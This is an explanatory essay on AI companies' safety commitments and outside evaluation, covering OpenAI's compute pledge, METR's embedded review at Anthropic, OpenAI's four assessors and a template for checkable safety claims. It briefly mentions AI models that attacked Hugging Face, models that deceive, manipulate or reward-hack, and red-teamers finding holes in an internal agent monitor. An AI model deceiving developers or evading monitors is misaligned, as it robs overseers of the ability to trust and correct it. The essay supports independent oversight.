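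Google DeepMind's revisions to its Frontier Safety Framework have mostly added detail. Google DeepMind (2025) said version 3.0 sharpened the definitions of its thresholds to identify the threats that need the strictest controls. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the changes, considers version 3.1 an improvement overall and praises a tougher security standard. It also calls the new governance section "thin" and says the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

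### How many promises companies have kept

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test their models before release and to protect the models' weights from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned eight of these commitments into a detailed marking scheme and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

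The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

The scores in this study measure whether the public can tell that companies kept their promises, and for about half of the marking scheme it couldn't. A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because a company could have excellent security and sensibly say nothing about it. A score can also be too high, because a company can disclose a procedure and then follow it badly. OpenAI (2025) gave its own account of its commitments that February, pointing to its safety teams and its Safety Advisory Group. Outsiders can easily confirm that a committee exists, but its existence is weak evidence that it ever stops anything.

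Promises with numbers in them should be easier to check. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years, and it set up a team to do the work. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team after both its leaders left. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team never got close to 20%.

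This is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI wasn't keeping the promise while the team existed, but even this promise is hard to call broken. The four years don't end until July 2027. The 20% was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, so if its supply has grown tenfold since then, it could fulfil the whole pledge with 2% of one year's current supply. OpenAI also didn't specify what would count as alignment research. Training a model to refuse questions about nerve agents might count under a loose definition but not under a strict one. To make the pledge checkable, OpenAI would have had to state the total in processor-hours, define alignment research, and publish how much computing power it had used for it each year.

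### METR inside Anthropic

If companies assess their own safety, the obvious remedy is to let outsiders check. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and called on other leading developers to do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. The company had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

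Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in a few narrow categories set in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

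Anthropic chose METR but doesn't pay it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR accepted only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. METR can afford to work unpaid. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

The first major result came on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic since 12 August, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

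Readers can't examine most of the reasons for that conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". For this report, the company could remove any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it announced in October. The work had begun two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference. If later reports are redacted as broadly, Anthropic will have broken its October promise.

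Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. This is a real safety concern, because publishing such information would worsen the danger the report was measuring. But a company protecting its trade secrets would give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more. METR could still disclose how much was missing and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. If outside reviewers didn't have that right, a company could remove every unfavorable fact and publish the rest as a clean report.

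Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had proposed a higher standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argued that outside scientists should see enough evidence to make the hard judgments themselves, so that they have to trust only that evaluators aren't lying. They could then also spot an evaluator who was too friendly to a company. METR's report on Anthropic falls well short of that standard, while the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which Cotra co-wrote, came much closer.

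*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no. METR has said that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

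The last objection is the hardest to answer. A bank can't expel a government examiner for writing an unwelcome report, but Anthropic could end METR's access, and METR's staff know this. Still, METR's record on independence is better than Gyges's argument would predict. In May, METR published two versions of a review of an earlier Risk Report, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public report to match the later one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold", which a friendly evaluator wouldn't have volunteered. But METR has not yet had to report that a model Anthropic badly wants to use is too dangerous, which would be a much harder test of its independence.

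### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman similarly pledged employee-like access on 12 September. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, but the access was narrower than he had promised.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, states its terms most explicitly. It says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will spend six weeks from early December checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves each staff member who takes part and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to redact non-public information.

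Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because one of the models that attacked Hugging Face in July was an internal research model. If Transluce found a similar problem in another such model, the public wouldn't learn of it from the report. Some people with power over the company would, because the full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

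Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but if a problem left no records, an employee who knows about it may not be much help.

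METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies how models work internally and will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers so they can fix problems. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it isn't much of an outside check.

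OpenAI can ask the assessors to delay publication, and the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include periods for responsible disclosure. A short delay makes sense if a report describes a flaw that attackers could use before OpenAI fixes it, but holding the report until after a product launch would defeat much of its purpose.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone the company hasn't already approved. None of the assessors can read the staff's internal Slack messages. Access to those messages might have helped before the July break-in, when OpenAI's leaders missed the early signs.

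OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. But Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. To fulfil the accord, OpenAI only has to partner with independent evaluators, so it has plausibly kept that commitment but not Altman's. Transluce expects to return in early 2027 with broader access. If that access still falls far short of an employee's, it will be fair to say that Altman's pledge has failed.

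The four embedded assessments are too new to have produced findings, but earlier visits suggest that even limited access can be useful. In October METR reported that one person from METR and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

### Making the checks compulsory

All these arrangements depend on the companies' consent. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed legislation that would change this. Leading developers would have to carry out risk assessments, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices. The government could block risky training. A company with a much stronger new model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

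A law would address Gyges's best objection by preventing companies from expelling evaluators over unwelcome reports. It would also remove the excuse in OpenAI's clause about careless rivals, at least for rivals in the same country. The proposed wait is fairly modest. By METR's measure, AI's time horizon doubles about every 110 days, so even a 90-day wait is shorter than one doubling.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Compulsory testing could help Anthropic, which already has evaluators in its offices, though less so if the law exempted small developers. If the law let each company choose its own evaluators, companies could pick lenient ones, and the public might trust the results too much.

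Cotra's essay, which predates Amodei's plan, suggests a different difficulty. Cotra thinks companies' claims about keeping control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove, and that nobody has settled methods for measuring this risk. A law can force a company to take a test, but someone has to know what counts as passing. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to concentrate on producing evidence first. Apollo Research is more optimistic, and its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. The two approaches are compatible if investigators use the evidence to make the claims more precise.

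### A template for a checkable claim

A checkable safety claim needs six parts: the system and its version, the threat, the result that would count as failure, the tester, a rule for publishing the results, and the company's promise of what it will do if the claim fails.

One claim to try this on comes from Anthropic's public Risk Report of August 2026. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The number makes this more precise than most safety claims, but the sentence leaves out how to measure the speed-up and how sure Anthropic was. Below is one way to complete it, using terms Anthropic hasn't agreed to.

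| Part | Checkable version |
|---|---|
| System and version | The models Anthropic's researchers were using on 15 July 2026 |
| Threat | AI speeds up AI development so much that safety work can't keep up |
| Failure | The 95% confidence interval for Anthropic's rate of progress, compared with March 2024 to October 2025, reaches 2 or more |
| Tester | METR, using Anthropic's private data and a method it publishes in advance |
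| Publication | METR publishes the estimate and the interval within 30 days, and Anthropic can't redact either |
| If the claim fails | Anthropic corrects the report and doesn't use a stronger model for research until outsiders have reviewed its safeguards |

METR's November report included a measurement of this kind, based on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The measurement runs past July, so it is only a rough substitute for the test in the table. But the claim would fail on these figures, because the interval extends well beyond 2.

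A different failure rule would give the opposite result. If the claim failed only when the central estimate reached 2, then 1.9 would pass. It would pass more comfortably if the rule counted only the speed-up caused by AI. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

METR also got 1.4 when it included other developers' models, and between 1.1 and 2.9 with other reasonable methods. A company that picked the rule after seeing the results could therefore choose whether it passed.

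The drawback of the strict rule in the table is that a company whose true rate was only 1.3 could fail because the data were too noisy to rule out 2. But this puts the burden on the company, which controls the data and could supply more. The rule would also have brought Anthropic's public statement closer to what it believed. In its private report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought that was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public sentence fairly summarized Anthropic's best guess but left out the doubt that an outside reader most needed to know about.
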